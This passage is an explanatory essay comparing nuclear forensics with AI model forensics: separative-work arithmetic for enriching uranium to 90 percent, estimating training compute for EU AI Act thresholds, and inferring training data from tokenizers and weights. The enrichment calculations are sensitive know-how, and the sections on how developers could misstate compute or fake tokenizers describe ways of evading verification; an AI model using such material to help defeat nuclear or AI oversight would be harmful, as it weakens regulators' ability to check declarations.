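An enrichment plant splits its feed into a richer product and a poorer remainder, the tails. The amount of uranium going in must equal the amount coming out, and the same holds for uranium-235. These two balances determine how much feed the plant needs for each kilogram of product.

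Separative work depends on a value function, V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x)), where x is the proportion of uranium-235. V is zero for an even mixture and grows as x approaches 0 or 1. Separative work is the value of the product plus the value of the tails minus the value of the feed, each multiplied by its mass in kilograms. The calculation below is for 1 kg of uranium at 90 percent, made from natural uranium (0.711 percent) with tails of 0.3 percent.

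1. The feed is (0.90 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003), or about 218.2 kg. The tails are the other 217.2 kg.
2. The values are V(0.90) = 1.758, V(0.003) = 5.771 and V(0.00711) = 4.869.
3. The separative work is 1 × 1.758 + 217.2 × 5.771 − 218.2 × 4.869, or about 193 SWU.

The sample contains neither the feed nor the tails, so the analyst has to assume the uranium-235 content of both. An operator with plenty of ore and few centrifuges will leave more uranium-235 in the tails, which reduces the separative work needed.

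| Uranium-235 left in the tails | Natural uranium needed per kg at 90 percent | Separative work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 percent | 176 kg | 227 SWU |
| 0.3 percent | 218 kg | 193 SWU |
| 0.4 percent | 288 kg | 170 SWU |

Even with unlimited natural uranium and tails barely poorer than the feed, the formula never gives less than about 130 SWU per kilogram of product. A real plant does somewhat more work than the formula gives, because mixing streams of different enrichment undoes some of the separation.

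The other assumption is that the plant started from natural uranium. If it started from reactor fuel at 4.5 percent, it would need only about 60 SWU to make the kilogram. But making the 21 kg of reactor fuel had already taken about 133 SWU, so the total is again 193. The product reflects this total, including the work done before the uranium reached the plant.

Later use can hide some of that work. Putting the Ruse powder's 72.7 percent into the formula gives about 154 SWU per kilogram. However, only about 64 of every 100 uranium atoms in the original fuel were left, so each kilogram of powder came from nearly 1.6 kg of 90 percent enriched fuel, which took about 300 SWU to produce. An analyst can tell from the uranium-236 that the first figure is too low.

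Separative work does not depend on the machine. A modern centrifuge plant uses 50 to 60 kilowatt-hours per SWU, and a gaseous diffusion plant, the older technology, uses about 2,400 to 2,500. The kilogram in the example would take 193 SWU in either plant, but roughly 10,000 kilowatt-hours by centrifuge and nearly half a million by diffusion.

### The estimate for a training run

The usual estimate of training compute is 6 × active parameters × training tokens, where the parameters are the model's weights. For each token, the model's prediction uses each active weight in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per weight, for a total of six.

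The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain who must comply with the EU's AI Act, include this formula for dense language models. For a mixture of experts, *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, counts only the weights that each token uses.

Solar Open 100B, an open-weight mixture of experts from the South Korean company Upstage, has 102.6 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active for any one token. Upstage pretrained it on 19.7 trillion tokens, according to its *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026). Pretraining therefore took an estimated 6 × 12 billion × 19.7 trillion operations, or about 1.4 × 10²⁴. A later stage, which Upstage calls mid-training, used another 1.15 trillion tokens and brings the total to about 1.5 × 10²⁴. Counting all 102.6 billion parameters would give 1.2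 × 10²⁵ for pretraining alone, above the threshold of 10²⁵ at which the AI Act presumes that a model may pose a systemic risk.

An investigator can check the first of these numbers against the weights. The tensor sizes show 48 layers of 129 experts, each with about 15.7 million weights. Each token uses nine experts per layer, or 6.8 billion active weights. Attention and the vocabulary tables add 5.2 billion, for a total of 12 billion. Only the number of experts per token comes from the editable configuration file. An investigator could test that number by running the model with other values, since its predictions should be worse with a value it was not trained for.

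Readers can't check the figure of 19.7 trillion tokens against the tensor sizes, so they have to rely on Upstage's statement. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pretraining, checks separately whether they disclose the compute used in the final run and the type and amount of hardware.

A hardware estimate, which multiplies the number of chips, the running time, the chips' peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved, gives a partial check. Upstage had 480 NVIDIA B200 chips and reached 7,200 tokens per second. This must be the speed of each chip, because at 7,200 tokens per second in total the run would have lasted about 87 years. At 7,200 per chip it would have taken 66 days, which fits Upstage's plan to finish within three months. Each chip would have performed about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, roughly half the peak speed that the Commission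 assumes for the older H100.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, recommends that developers report both estimates, because a large gap between them may indicate a false declaration. The estimates for Solar Open 100B are compatible, but all the inputs come from Upstage, and a company that wanted to misstate its token count could adjust the reported running time to match.

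### How little the size of a model reveals

A model's size is only a rough guide to its training compute, because developers train models of the same size on very different amounts of text. *ÜberWeb* lists three models with about 8 billion parameters.

| Model | Training tokens | Estimated compute |
|---|---|---|
| DatologyAI 8B | 1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²² |
| Llama 8B | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |

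The largest run took 36 times as much compute as the smallest. Of the three models, only Qwen3-8B would be illegal under MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. A smaller model can take more compute than a larger one. Among the European Commission's examples, a model with 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10²³ operations and one with 3.8 billion parameters took 7.5 × 10²².

Even the size of a closed model is uncertain. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates it by giving a model fragments of scripture, classic novels and other texts that nearly every developer trains on, and measuring how often the model predicts the next word correctly. The number of parameters limits how much a model can memorise, so good recall implies a minimum size. Nikolić describes the results as conservative lower bounds. They cover only the parameter count, and the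 token count is still missing.

Nobody appears to have published a method for estimating how many tokens a model was trained on from its finished weights. Even *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025), which tries to find data equivalent to what a developer used for fine-tuning, assumes the investigator already has the starting weights and knows the number of training steps.

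Under the EU's AI Act, a company that modifies someone else's model may become responsible for it if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. The company may well have the complete weights and still not know that original figure. Fixed fallback thresholds apply when it cannot be expected to know or estimate the figure, according to *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May.

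### Reused weights

The formula counts the tokens of one run, so it misses the effort that went into any earlier model whose weights the run started from. The 13 trillion tokens that Huawei reported for Pangu Pro MoE would therefore understate the total effort if Huawei had started from Qwen, as HonestAGI claimed. The figure for Solar Open 100B likewise assumes that Upstage started from random weights, which critics publicly questioned.

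Solar Open 2, which Upstage released in July 2026, is a declared case. It has 250 billion parameters, 15 billion of them active. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) says that Upstage copied 5.69 billion weights, about 2.3 percent of the new model, from Solar Open 100B. The copied parts include the vocabulary tables, the attention matrices of 12 layers and the one expert in each layer that every token passes through. Upstage gave random values to the rest, including the other 320 experts in each layer, and then trained the model on about 12 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations for this training.

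To measure the benefit, Upstage trained two smaller versions with 200 billion parameters that differed only in their starting weights. The version with copied weights needed 12.6 billion tokens to reach a certain training error, while the one with random weights needed 21.5 billion. The 41 percent saving applies only to the early part of training. The 8.9 billion tokens saved correspond to about 8 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a thousandth of the full run. The advantage was still growing when the comparison ended, and Upstage does not report how much of it would remain after trillions of tokens.

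The Commission's accounting rule gives a very different number because it counts the compute behind existing weights towards the cumulative total of a model built from them. Adding Solar Open 100B's 1.5 × 10²⁴ would raise Solar Open 2's total to about 2.6 × 10²⁴. The guidelines have no rule for scaling down the inherited compute when a developer copies only a small part of a model. Depending on the method, that compute is either negligible or more than half of the total.

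Separative work on uranium adds up exactly across plants, as in the reactor fuel example, so an analyst who assumes natural feed gets the right total without knowing how many plants took part. The head start from copied weights, however, varies with which parts the developer copied and how well they suit the new architecture.

An investigator might still detect the copying itself. Solar Open 2 is an undisputed example of inherited weights that were trained further on about 12 trillion tokens, and Upstage has published both models. The attention matrices in the 12 layers have the same dimensions, so anyone could compare them entry by entry to measure how much resemblance is left. That measurement is missing from the Pangu case.

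### Effort that the weights do not record

Developers often train on the same text more than once. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 2.6 billion parameters whose developer had only 61 billion tokens of data but went through them 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion training tokens. An investigator who worked out the size of the dataset from the weights and assumed one pass would underestimate the compute by a factor of 164. After 10 trillion tokens, when Solar Open 2's average score had stopped improving, Upstage trained it again on only the best trillion, and the score rose.

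Generating training text with other models also takes compute. Solar Open 100B's training data included 4.5 trillion tokens that Upstage generated with its own Solar Pro 2 and various open models. Generating a token takes about a third of the operations of training on it, because it requires only the prediction step. Generating all 4.5 trillion tokens with a model that has 12 billion active parameters would add about 1.1 × 10²³ operations, equal to 8 percent of the pretraining total. The Commission wants developers to include this compute if the data are not public, along with the compute used to generate samples they discarded.

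When a model is distilled from a teacher, the Commission does not count the compute used to train the teacher. For Solar Open 2, Upstage trained twelve specialist models, including ones for coding and office work, and distilled them into the single model it released. The final weights contain at least some of the specialists' abilities, but the declared total does not have to include the specialists' training compute.

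The formula fits reinforcement learning badly, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer rewards success. Generating attempts can take most of the compute, and the developer may use only some of them to update the weights. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20 percent of the compute for its R1 model on training after pretraining. A formula based on pretraining tokens would leave out that share.

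Upstage's figures suggest that the omission can be larger. The *Solar Open 2* model card lists 2 million GPU-hours of training on B200 chips. If those chips had matched their best speed from training Solar Open 100B, they would have performed about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, 3.5 times the formula's estimate. The card does not break down the hours, so much of the gap could come from reinforcement learning and the twelve specialists, or from a slower architecture or failed runs.

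### Compute from capability scores

Test scores also give evidence of a model's training compute, because larger runs generally produce more capable models. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators look for undeclared runs by investigating any model that scores far better than expected from its declared compute.

Compute is hard to estimate from a test score because developers keep finding ways to reach the same score with less of it. Upstage tested the architectures of its two Solar models on small versions with 10 billion parameters, keeping everything else the same. The old architecture needed 671 billion tokens to score 0.55 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the new one needed 210 billion. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the figures were 377 billion and 210 billion. A regulator who had calibrated the relationship between score and compute on the old architecture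 would overestimate the new model's compute by a factor of 3.2 using MMLU and 1.8 using HellaSwag.

Better data have a similar effect. Solar Open 100B matched the English scores of GLM-4.5-Base, a Chinese model of about the same size, after training on 48 percent as many tokens as GLM-4.5-Base used in total, and matched its Korean scores after 77 percent. An estimate of training compute based on scores again depends on the test, and a developer who focuses training on a test's subjects can raise the model's score without a larger run.

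The scores of the finished Solar models are harder to interpret. Solar Open 2 scores higher on every benchmark for which its model card lists both models, including 86.2 against 80.4 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. By the formula, though, its pretraining took about 30 percent less compute. A regulator who used the scores to rank the two pretraining runs by compute would get the order wrong, although the GPU-hours don't show whether Solar Open 2 took more compute overall.

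The analogy with enrichment is weakest here. A better centrifuge uses less electricity but doesn't change the number of SWU needed. A better chip likewise lowers the cost of a training run without changing the number of operations, but a better architecture or dataset reduces the number of operations needed. To estimate training compute from a score, an investigator would need to know which methods the developer had, and so at least roughly when the model was trained.

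### Lower bound, upper bound or neither

A model's weights do not give an upper bound on training compute, because a developer can repeat the same data or keep training long after the model has stopped improving, and the size of the tensors does not limit how often. Enriched uranium does not give a strict upper bound on separative work either, since a plant can waste work. But ore and electricity both cost money, so operators have a reason to keep the tails assay within a fairly narrow range. Between 0.2 and 0.4 percent, the estimate of separative work varies only from 227 to 170 SWU.

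Training compute has a strict lower bound for a model trained from scratch, but the bound is too small to be useful. If a model with 12 billion active parameters could recite a billion tokens of text, its developer must have trained it on at least those tokens, which takes about 7 × 10¹⁹ operations. Solar Open 100B's pretraining took about 20,000 times as many.

A model's capability gives a more useful, though provisional, lower bound on its training compute. If the most efficient known run that reached a given score took 10²⁴ operations, an inspector could reasonably presume that an undeclared model with the same score took at least that many. The presumption fails if the developer found a better method, distilled a stronger model or started from someone else's weights. The bound also has to be lowered whenever someone publishes a more efficient run, whereas the 130 SWU needed to produce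 a kilogram of 90 percent uranium does not change.

A developer can misstate training compute much more easily than a state can misstate enrichment. A state that has produced uranium at 90 percent cannot credibly claim to have done almost no separative work unless it says where it got enriched feed, whereas a developer can claim almost any token count. A developer might understate the count to stay under a treaty limit, or overstate it after copying a competitor's model to make training from scratch look plausible.

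Inspectors with access to a data centre could measure the training effort as it happens. In simulations reported in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), a power meter outside the building's control systems detected at least 96 percent of training runs that operators did not try to hide.

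## Trace impurities and tokenizers: seized Australian ore concentrate and token vocabularies

Analysts identify the mine an ore came from by its trace impurities. Separative work doesn't depend on which mine supplied the ore, and the proportions of isotopes in natural uranium are nearly the same everywhere. Similarly, an estimate of training compute doesn't show what text a developer used. The tokenizer may offer clues, because developers build its vocabulary by counting strings in a large body of text.

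### The powder in the drug laboratory

In early 2009, police raided an illegal drug laboratory in the suburbs of a major Australian city and found a radioactive green powder in a small glass jar labelled "Gamma Source". This seizure was separate from that of the two depleted powders in Victoria. Keegan, Kristo and colleagues (2014), in *Nuclear forensic analysis of an unknown uranium ore concentrate sample*, identified the powder as the product of a uranium mill. A mill crushes ore, dissolves out the uranium and precipitates it as a powder that still contains traces of many other elements.

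The uranium had the natural isotope ratio, so nobody had enriched it or put it in a reactor. The team relied mainly on rare earth elements and on lead and strontium isotopes to find the mine.

The rare earths are a family of metals, from lanthanum to lutetium, with nearly identical chemistry. Milling affects them all in much the same way, so their proportions stay close to those in the ore, which depend on how the deposit formed. Analysts divide each element's concentration by its concentration in chondrites, a class of primitive meteorite, and plot the results side by side. This removes a zigzag that all natural rocks share because elements with even atomic numbers are more common than their odd-numbered neighbours. The curve for the seized powder closely followed the curves for ore and concentrate from Mary Kathleen, a former Australian uranium mine.

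Lead and strontium isotope ratios vary for a different reason, which is radioactive decay. Uranium and thorium decay into lead-206, lead-207 and lead-208, while the amount of lead-204 stays fixed. Strontium-87 builds up from rubidium in the same way, while the amount of strontium-86 stays fixed. The ratios therefore depend on the rock's age and how much uranium, thorium and rubidium it held. According to the 2016 review by Keegan and colleagues, the powder's strontium ratio was unusual and matched that of a known sample from Mary Kathleen. Its lead ratios also matched and were quite different from those of concentrates from other Australian and foreign mines.

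The team also compared the powder statistically with a database of concentrates from mines around the world and concluded that it most likely came from Mary Kathleen. The conclusion is fairly strong because the matches have separate causes. Another deposit that formed in the same way might have a similar rare-earth pattern but would be unlikely to have the same strontium and lead ratios too. The origin is still not certain, since the database may not include every mine.

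### Impurities from the ore and from the mill

The rare-earth pattern is a source signature that points to a deposit. Other impurities enter at the mill and are process signatures. The ratio of sulfate to chloride in the Australian powder strongly suggested that the mill had used sulfate to leach the uranium out of the ore. Such ratios can also come from the ore. Concentrates made from phosphate rock have a lot of fluoride relative to chloride because the rock contains fluoride.

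Mill impurities also helped to date the powder. A thorium-based decay clock put its last purification in January 1964, give or take 233 days, which overlapped with a period when the mine was working. But the impurities matched a later period, after the mill had switched from magnesia to ammonia to precipitate the uranium. Keegan and colleagues trusted the impurities over the thorium date. Thorium left in the product during milling makes the powder look older than it is, and ore concentrate is impure enough for that to happen.

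Under the microscope, the particles differed in size, shape and surface texture from those in the reference powder from Mary Kathleen. The review cites this as a reason to study how processing changes these features. The team gave the microscope evidence less weight than the isotope ratios and the rare earths.

Impurities don't always identify a specific mine. In 2003, nearly three kilograms of a wet, brownish-yellow uranium powder turned up in a shipment of scrap metal in Rotterdam harbour. It contained more than 0.1% each of aluminium, iron, sodium and several other elements. A European Commission laboratory in Karlsruhe used these elements, the rare earths and the isotope ratios to conclude that the powder probably came from the Middle East.

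The method also works only early in the production chain, because refining uranium into reactor fuel removes most of the impurities that came with the ore and can add new ones, such as corrosion from the vessels. An analyst with a fuel pellet therefore has much less evidence about the mine than one with a jar of concentrate.

### How byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary

Most language models use a tokenizer built by byte-pair encoding (BPE), a method first used to compress files. The training program splits text into words and each word into bytes, which for plain English are single letters. It then finds the most common pair of neighbouring pieces, joins that pair into a new token wherever it occurs, and repeats the process until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer wants, often 100,000 tokens or more. The ordered record of these joins is called the merge list.

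Suppose a developer trains a tokenizer on 1,000 words, of which 550 are English and 450 computer code. The English words are "the" (275 times), "then" (110) and "her" (165). The code words are "def" (270) and "ref" (180). Before any merges, h is followed by e 550 times and e by f 450 times, so the first merge makes "he". The first five merges are as follows.

| Merge | New token | Count | Strongest rival from the other kind of text | What the choice implies about the English share |
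|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | he | 550 | e + f (450) | at least 50 percent |
| 2 | ef | 450 | t + he (385) | at most 59 percent |
| 3 | the | 385 | d + ef (270) | at least 46 percent |
| 4 | def | 270 | he + r (165) | at most 67 percent |
| 5 | ref | 180 | he + r (165) | at most 57 percent |

An investigator who has only the merge list can work out the last column from separate samples of English and code. The pair h + e occurs ten times in ten typical English words, and e + f occurs ten times in ten typical code words. If the English share is a, h + e can be the first merge only if 10a is at least 10(1 − a), so a is at least one half. The fifth merge produces "ref", which occurs 4 times in ten code words, while he + r occurs 3 times in ten English words. So 4(1 − a) must be at least 3a, and a is at most 4/7. From five merges, the investigator can tell that the English share is between 50 and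 57 percent. The true figure is 55 percent.

The order of the merges matters because a different mixture might have produced the same five tokens in a different order, and an investigator with only an alphabetical list could not have told the two cases apart.

### The mixture as a linear program

Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, turned this reasoning into a method that works for real tokenizers. The investigator chooses n categories of text, such as languages, and collects a sample of each. The unknowns are the shares α₁ to αₙ, which are never negative and add up to 1. For every merge step t, the program applies all earlier merges to the samples and counts every pair. If cᵢ(p, t) is the frequency of pair p in category i at that step, and m is the pair that the tokenizer actually merged, then

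Σᵢ αᵢ cᵢ(m, t) ≥ Σᵢ αᵢ cᵢ(p, t) for every other pair p.

These inequalities are linear in the shares, so linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can solve them. But the investigator's samples are not the text that the developer used, so the counts will differ enough for some inequalities to contradict each other. Hayase and colleagues therefore add an allowance for error to each merge step and each pair, and choose the shares that make the total allowance as small as possible. The full problem has far too many inequalities to solve at once, so their program starts with a few, solves, adds inequalities that the answer breaks, and solves again. Solving for a commercial tokenizer can take up to a day.

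To test the method, they trained 100 tokenizers per setting on 10 gigabytes of text mixed in known random proportions. The errors below are approximate because they are square roots of the reported average squared errors.

| Mixture | Random guess | Sorting the vocabulary by category | Linear program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 human languages | 12 points | 5 points | 0.015 points |
| 10 programming languages | 12 points | 6 points | 0.07 points |
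| 5 kinds of text (web, books, Wikipedia, code, academic papers) | 20 points | 15 points | 1.3 points |

The second method in the table assigns each token to the category where it is most common and counts the tokens. It does not use the merge order, and its errors are about ten to several hundred times as large as the linear program's.

The figures for the linear program are best cases, because the researchers' samples came from the same collections as the training text. When they instead trained tokenizers on web pages in ten languages and estimated the frequencies from Wikipedia, the typical error rose from 0.015 points to about 1.7, still well below the 12 points of a random guess. An outsider studying a commercial tokenizer is closer to this second situation, and can probably estimate the large shares to within a few points.

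### Estimates for commercial tokenizers

Companies often publish the tokenizers of closed models so that customers, who pay by the token, can predict their bills. This let Hayase and colleagues study models whose weights are not public.

| Tokenizer | Estimated training text |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99 percent English |
| GPT-3.5, also used for GPT-4 | 63 percent code, 3 percent non-English text |
| GPT-4o | 39 percent non-English text |
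| Claude 1 and 2 | 58 percent code, 39 percent English |
| Mistral NeMo | 47 percent non-English text |

Some of these figures agree with what the companies have said. For example, OpenAI filtered GPT-2's training text to keep only English, and said GPT-4o was better at other languages. This agreement is encouraging, although a rough method would also have found that GPT-2's text was English.

The estimates for books are less certain. The method estimates that the tokenizer of Meta's first Llama model was trained on 23 percent books and 11 percent web text, while Meta reported 4.5 percent books and more than 80 percent web text for the model's training data. Hayase and colleagues suggest that Meta trained the tokenizer on different data, with more books because their vocabulary is more standard. That is plausible, but the method also estimates 7 to 26 percent books for every tokenizer they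 studied, including 15 percent for GPT-2, whose dataset did not deliberately include any. If the web pages in the training data resemble books more than the investigators' web samples do, the method will overestimate the book share for every tokenizer.

The first 100,000 merges in Llama 3's tokenizer are the same as GPT-3.5's, in the same order, and Meta then added 27,744 more. Independent training would not produce the same list, so the match identifies the list's source as strongly as a line-by-line match would for two models' weights. Meta took the list from OpenAI, which had published it, so the match is not evidence about the weights. Hayase and colleagues applied their method to the added merges alone and estimated that Meta had chosen them from text that was 48 percent non-English and 30 percent code.

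A developer can avoid this analysis by not publishing the merge list. *Train It and Forget It* (2025) argues that a tokenizer can run without one, and notes that a bare vocabulary is harder to exploit because it does not record the order of the merges. With Claude 3, Anthropic stopped publishing its tokenizer altogether.

### Spam in GPT-4o's vocabulary

In 2024 the journalist Zeyi Yang reported that GPT-4o's Chinese tokens were full of spam, pornography and gambling phrases, as cited in *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024). For *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a panel of experts review all of GPT-4o's tokens longer than two Chinese characters, about 1,660, and the panel classed 773 of them (46.6 percent) as polluted. Of these, 459 related to gambling and 219 to pornography, and the rest were mostly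 video sites and odd phrases that make no sense alone. The share was 1 percent or less in the vocabularies of DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen models.

Spammers paste the same phrase into many web pages, and BPE builds tokens from frequent strings regardless of meaning, so it can produce tokens like these, which nobody at OpenAI would have chosen. In mC4, a public collection of web text, Zhang and colleagues found a Chinese news site with ordinary articles and gambling spam at the top and bottom of the page. One of GPT-4o's tokens appeared there 67 times.

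They found no polluted tokens in the vocabulary that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 share, and suggest that its training text may have been clean. Another possible explanation is that the text contained polluted phrases too rare to become tokens, just as ore concentrate can contain an impurity below the detection limit. Only 3 percent of the text was non-English, so few Chinese phrases of any kind were frequent enough to become tokens. Llama 3's vocabulary includes GPT-3.5's and, by their figures, has only about 104 long Chinese tokens, so GPT-3.5's has no more than that.

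Zhang and colleagues also tried to estimate how much spam was in GPT-4o's Chinese training text. They trained tokenizers on public datasets, where they could count every token, and found a rough relationship between a token's position in the vocabulary and its frequency. The name of a Japanese pornographic actress is number 185,946 in GPT-4o's vocabulary. From the positions of this token and three related ones, they estimated that pages connected with her made up about 0.5 percent of the Chinese text. Only OpenAI could check the estimate, which relies on the assumption that the tokenizer and the model were trained on the same text.

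GPT-4o's behaviour suggests that its tokenizer and the model itself did not learn from quite the same text. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to repeat Chinese tokens, it succeeded 96 percent of the time with ordinary tokens and 54 percent with polluted ones. GPT-4-turbo, which has the older vocabulary, repeated both kinds perfectly. The team thinks the spam was present in pretraining and absent from later training.

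### Under-trained tokens

A token that is in the vocabulary but was rare or missing when the developer trained the model is called under-trained. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, found a way to detect such tokens from the weights. Every token has an embedding, a list of numbers that the model looks up when it reads the token. In most models, training adjusts an embedding only when its token appears in the text. Otherwise the embedding keeps its small starting values, or shrinks towards zero if the developer uses weight decay, which pulls weights down a little at every step. Tokens with unusually short embeddings are therefore the suspects. (Some models use one table for both reading and predicting tokens, and for these the method compares each embedding with those of tokens known to be unused.)

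Land and Bartolo then took the 2 percent of tokens that looked most suspicious and prompted the model to repeat each one. They confirmed a token as under-trained if the model gave it a probability below 1 percent. The results depend on how well the tokenizer suits the model's training text.

| Model | Tokenizer | Confirmed under-trained tokens, of about 1,000 tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | its own | 67 |
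| GPT-J | GPT-2's | 200 |
| Phi-2 | GPT-2's | 103 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | its own, trained on the same dataset as the model | 10 |
| Pythia 6.7B | GPT-NeoX's | 14 |
| OLMo 7B | GPT-NeoX's | 178 |

Pythia's developers borrowed a tokenizer and trained on the Pile, the dataset behind that tokenizer. Their model has almost as few under-trained tokens as GPT-NeoX. OLMo's developers borrowed the same tokenizer but trained on different data, and their model has many more. This suggests that the extra under-trained tokens come from the mismatch in data rather than from borrowing a tokenizer. But some of OLMo's problem tokens are combinations of punctuation marks, which may have more to do with how its developers cleaned their text than with what the text was about.

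OLMo's training data are public, so Land and Bartolo could compare the embeddings with actual token counts. The two were strongly correlated across ten orders of magnitude. Unlike the tokenizer, the embeddings are learned during the model's own training, so they should reflect the text it was trained on. An investigator might be able to use them to estimate the makeup of that text, although one model with public counts is little evidence for such a method.

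### Rare tokens and single websites

Hayase's method estimates the shares of broad categories, but a copyright holder would want to know whether the developer used one particular website. Tong, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, tested whether a tokenizer can reveal this, using 4,133 websites with about 1.7 million pages. They trained a target tokenizer on a random half of the sites, then 96 others on different random halves, so for any site they had some tokenizers trained with it and some without it. They looked for tokens that appeared only when the site was included.

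They measure success by the probability that a site from the training half scores higher than one from the other half, so 0.5 is chance. With 200,000 tokens, their best method reached 0.771, while comparing merge orders gave 0.495. A single website makes up too little of the text to change the merge order noticeably, but it can push a rare string over the threshold for becoming a token. One such token in OpenAI's vocabularies is "davidjl", which comes from a Reddit user's data.

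Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, raised the figure to 0.875 by measuring how much of a site's text consists of tokens that are rare in other tokenizers. Common strings enter the vocabulary whether or not the developer used the site, so their presence is not evidence that it did. Attempts to conceal the signal were only partly effective. Deleting about 115,000 rare tokens lowered the score to 0.591 but removed most of the vocabulary, and shuffling the merge order left the score at 0.71.

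For an accusation, the rate of false alarms matters more. If the method is allowed to wrongly flag 1 percent of the sites that were not used, it finds 37 percent of those that were. It also assumes that the investigator knows how the developer trained the tokenizer and has similar text. Both were true in the experiment because the same people set up both sides. But the background population is better than anything available for ore, because a laboratory cannot produce the same deposit with and without one ingredient. Tong and colleagues did the equivalent with tokenizers 96 times.

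### WARP: a data mixture from the weights

*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimates a training mixture from a model's weights, without using the tokenizer. The method applies to a fine-tuned model whose base model is available. The investigator needs to know the likely categories of the fine-tuning data and have labelled examples of each.

1. Blend the weights of the base model and the fine-tuned model in 15 different proportions. The blends stand in for the checkpoints that the developer did not release.
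2. For each blend, take 2,500 labelled examples and calculate how training on each one would change the weights. Score the example by how far that change points towards the fine-tuned model.
3. Average the scores by category. Categories that made up more of the fine-tuning data should score higher.
4. Convert the averages into shares, either with a fixed formula or with a small neural network trained on models whose mixtures are known.

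Huang and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models, BERT and GPT-2 Small, on 40 different mixtures from each of four datasets. The best versions of WARP had a mean absolute error of 0.046 on BERT and 0.104 on GPT-2 Small, or about 5 and 10 percentage points per category. Guessing equal shares had an error of 0.154. A simpler method, which checks how much better the fine-tuned model predicts each example than the base model does, had errors of 0.063 on BERT and 0.141 on GPT-2 Small.

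The averages make WARP look more reliable than it is. The simpler method was more accurate in four of the eight combinations of model and dataset. On a set of Yahoo questions with ten topics, WARP's error for GPT-2 Small was 0.063, hardly better than the 0.069 from guessing equal shares. WARP did best on news topics and Yelp reviews with BERT, where its error was a little over a third of the simpler method's.

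The experiments were also small, with two models of just over 100 million weights each and 5,000 examples per fine-tuning run. The categories were classes within one dataset, such as the star ratings of reviews, and the small neural network learned from models fine-tuned in the same way as the ones it was tested on. A developer's fine-tuning data may mix dozens of kinds of text over several stages of training, a case Huang and colleagues leave for future work. WARP also cannot estimate a pretraining mixture, because a model trained from scratch has no base model to compare with.

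### When the tokenizer comes from somewhere else

The rare earths in the Australian powder were mixed in with the uranium, so any sample an analyst took included them. A tokenizer is a separate file. A developer usually fixes it before training the model, and may train it on different text or take it from another company. OpenAI was still using GPT-4o's vocabulary in GPT-5 and gpt-oss in August 2025, so the gambling phrases in those models' vocabularies are evidence about the text used to train GPT-4o's tokenizer, which may differ a good deal from GPT-5's training text. A developer can also replace a tokenizer and train the model to use the new one, as HonestAGI suspected Huawei of doing with Pangu Pro MoE.

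A tokenizer is in some ways more like the jar that held the powder. It was a Vegemite jar of a kind made between 1956 and 1991, which fitted an Australian origin, but somebody could have put powder from any country in it. Keegan and colleagues could rely on the isotopes and rare earths without the jar. An investigator with a model's weights can similarly use the embeddings to check whether the model was trained on the sort of text that its tokenizer suggests. A large number of under-trained tokens would be a reason to distrust any estimate of the model's training data based on the merge list.

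Even a tokenizer that matches its model usually reveals less about origin than the impurities did in the Australian case, where the evidence favoured one mine. Any developer who trains a tokenizer on about 60 percent code will get a merge list like GPT-3.5's in the parts that reflect code, so the estimated mixture is a process signature. Rare tokens can point to particular websites, but many developers collect text from the same web.

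It is fairly easy to conceal the source in both fields, since refining removes the ore's impurities and a developer can withhold the tokenizer's merge list. Faking a source is much easier with tokenizers. To pass off one mine's concentrate as another's, someone would have to adjust the levels of more than a dozen rare earths and the isotope ratios of lead and strontium without leaving traces of the chemicals used. A developer could make a misleading tokenizer by training it on text of their choice, which takes a tiny fraction of the computing needed to train the model.

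## Particle shape, architecture and training recipe: uranium oxides and the Solar Open 100B dispute

In the Australian case, the green powder agreed with ore concentrate from Mary Kathleen in its rare earths and isotopes, but its surface texture was different, and the investigators could not tell how much that mattered. A particle's shape depends much more on how the powder was made, including the chemical used to precipitate the uranium and the furnace temperature, than on where it was made.

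An AI model's architecture and training settings also reflect methods that other developers can read about and adopt. In January 2026 the head of one South Korean AI company accused another company of deriving its model from a Chinese one, based largely on similarities of this kind. He apologised within two days.

### From solution to oxide

A mill adds one of several chemicals to precipitate uranium from solution. McDonald, Sentz and colleagues (2023), in *Review of multi-faceted morphologic signatures of actinide process materials*, list the usual solids: ammonium diuranate, ammonium uranyl carbonate, magnesium diuranate, sodium diuranate and uranyl peroxide. The chemical added determines which solid forms, and each solid has particles of a different size and shape.

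Calcination, or heating, then drives off water and some oxygen, leaving a uranium oxide. The heat changes the particles, but they keep some features of the original solid. An analyst with only the oxide may therefore be able to learn which chemical the mill used and roughly how hot the furnace was.

The heating method matters too. In 1959 the chemists Francis and Sowden warmed plutonium oxalate from room temperature to 500 °C and got crystals that they could grind to an even powder. When they put it into a furnace already at 500 °C, the crystals broke up, presumably because gas escaped so quickly.

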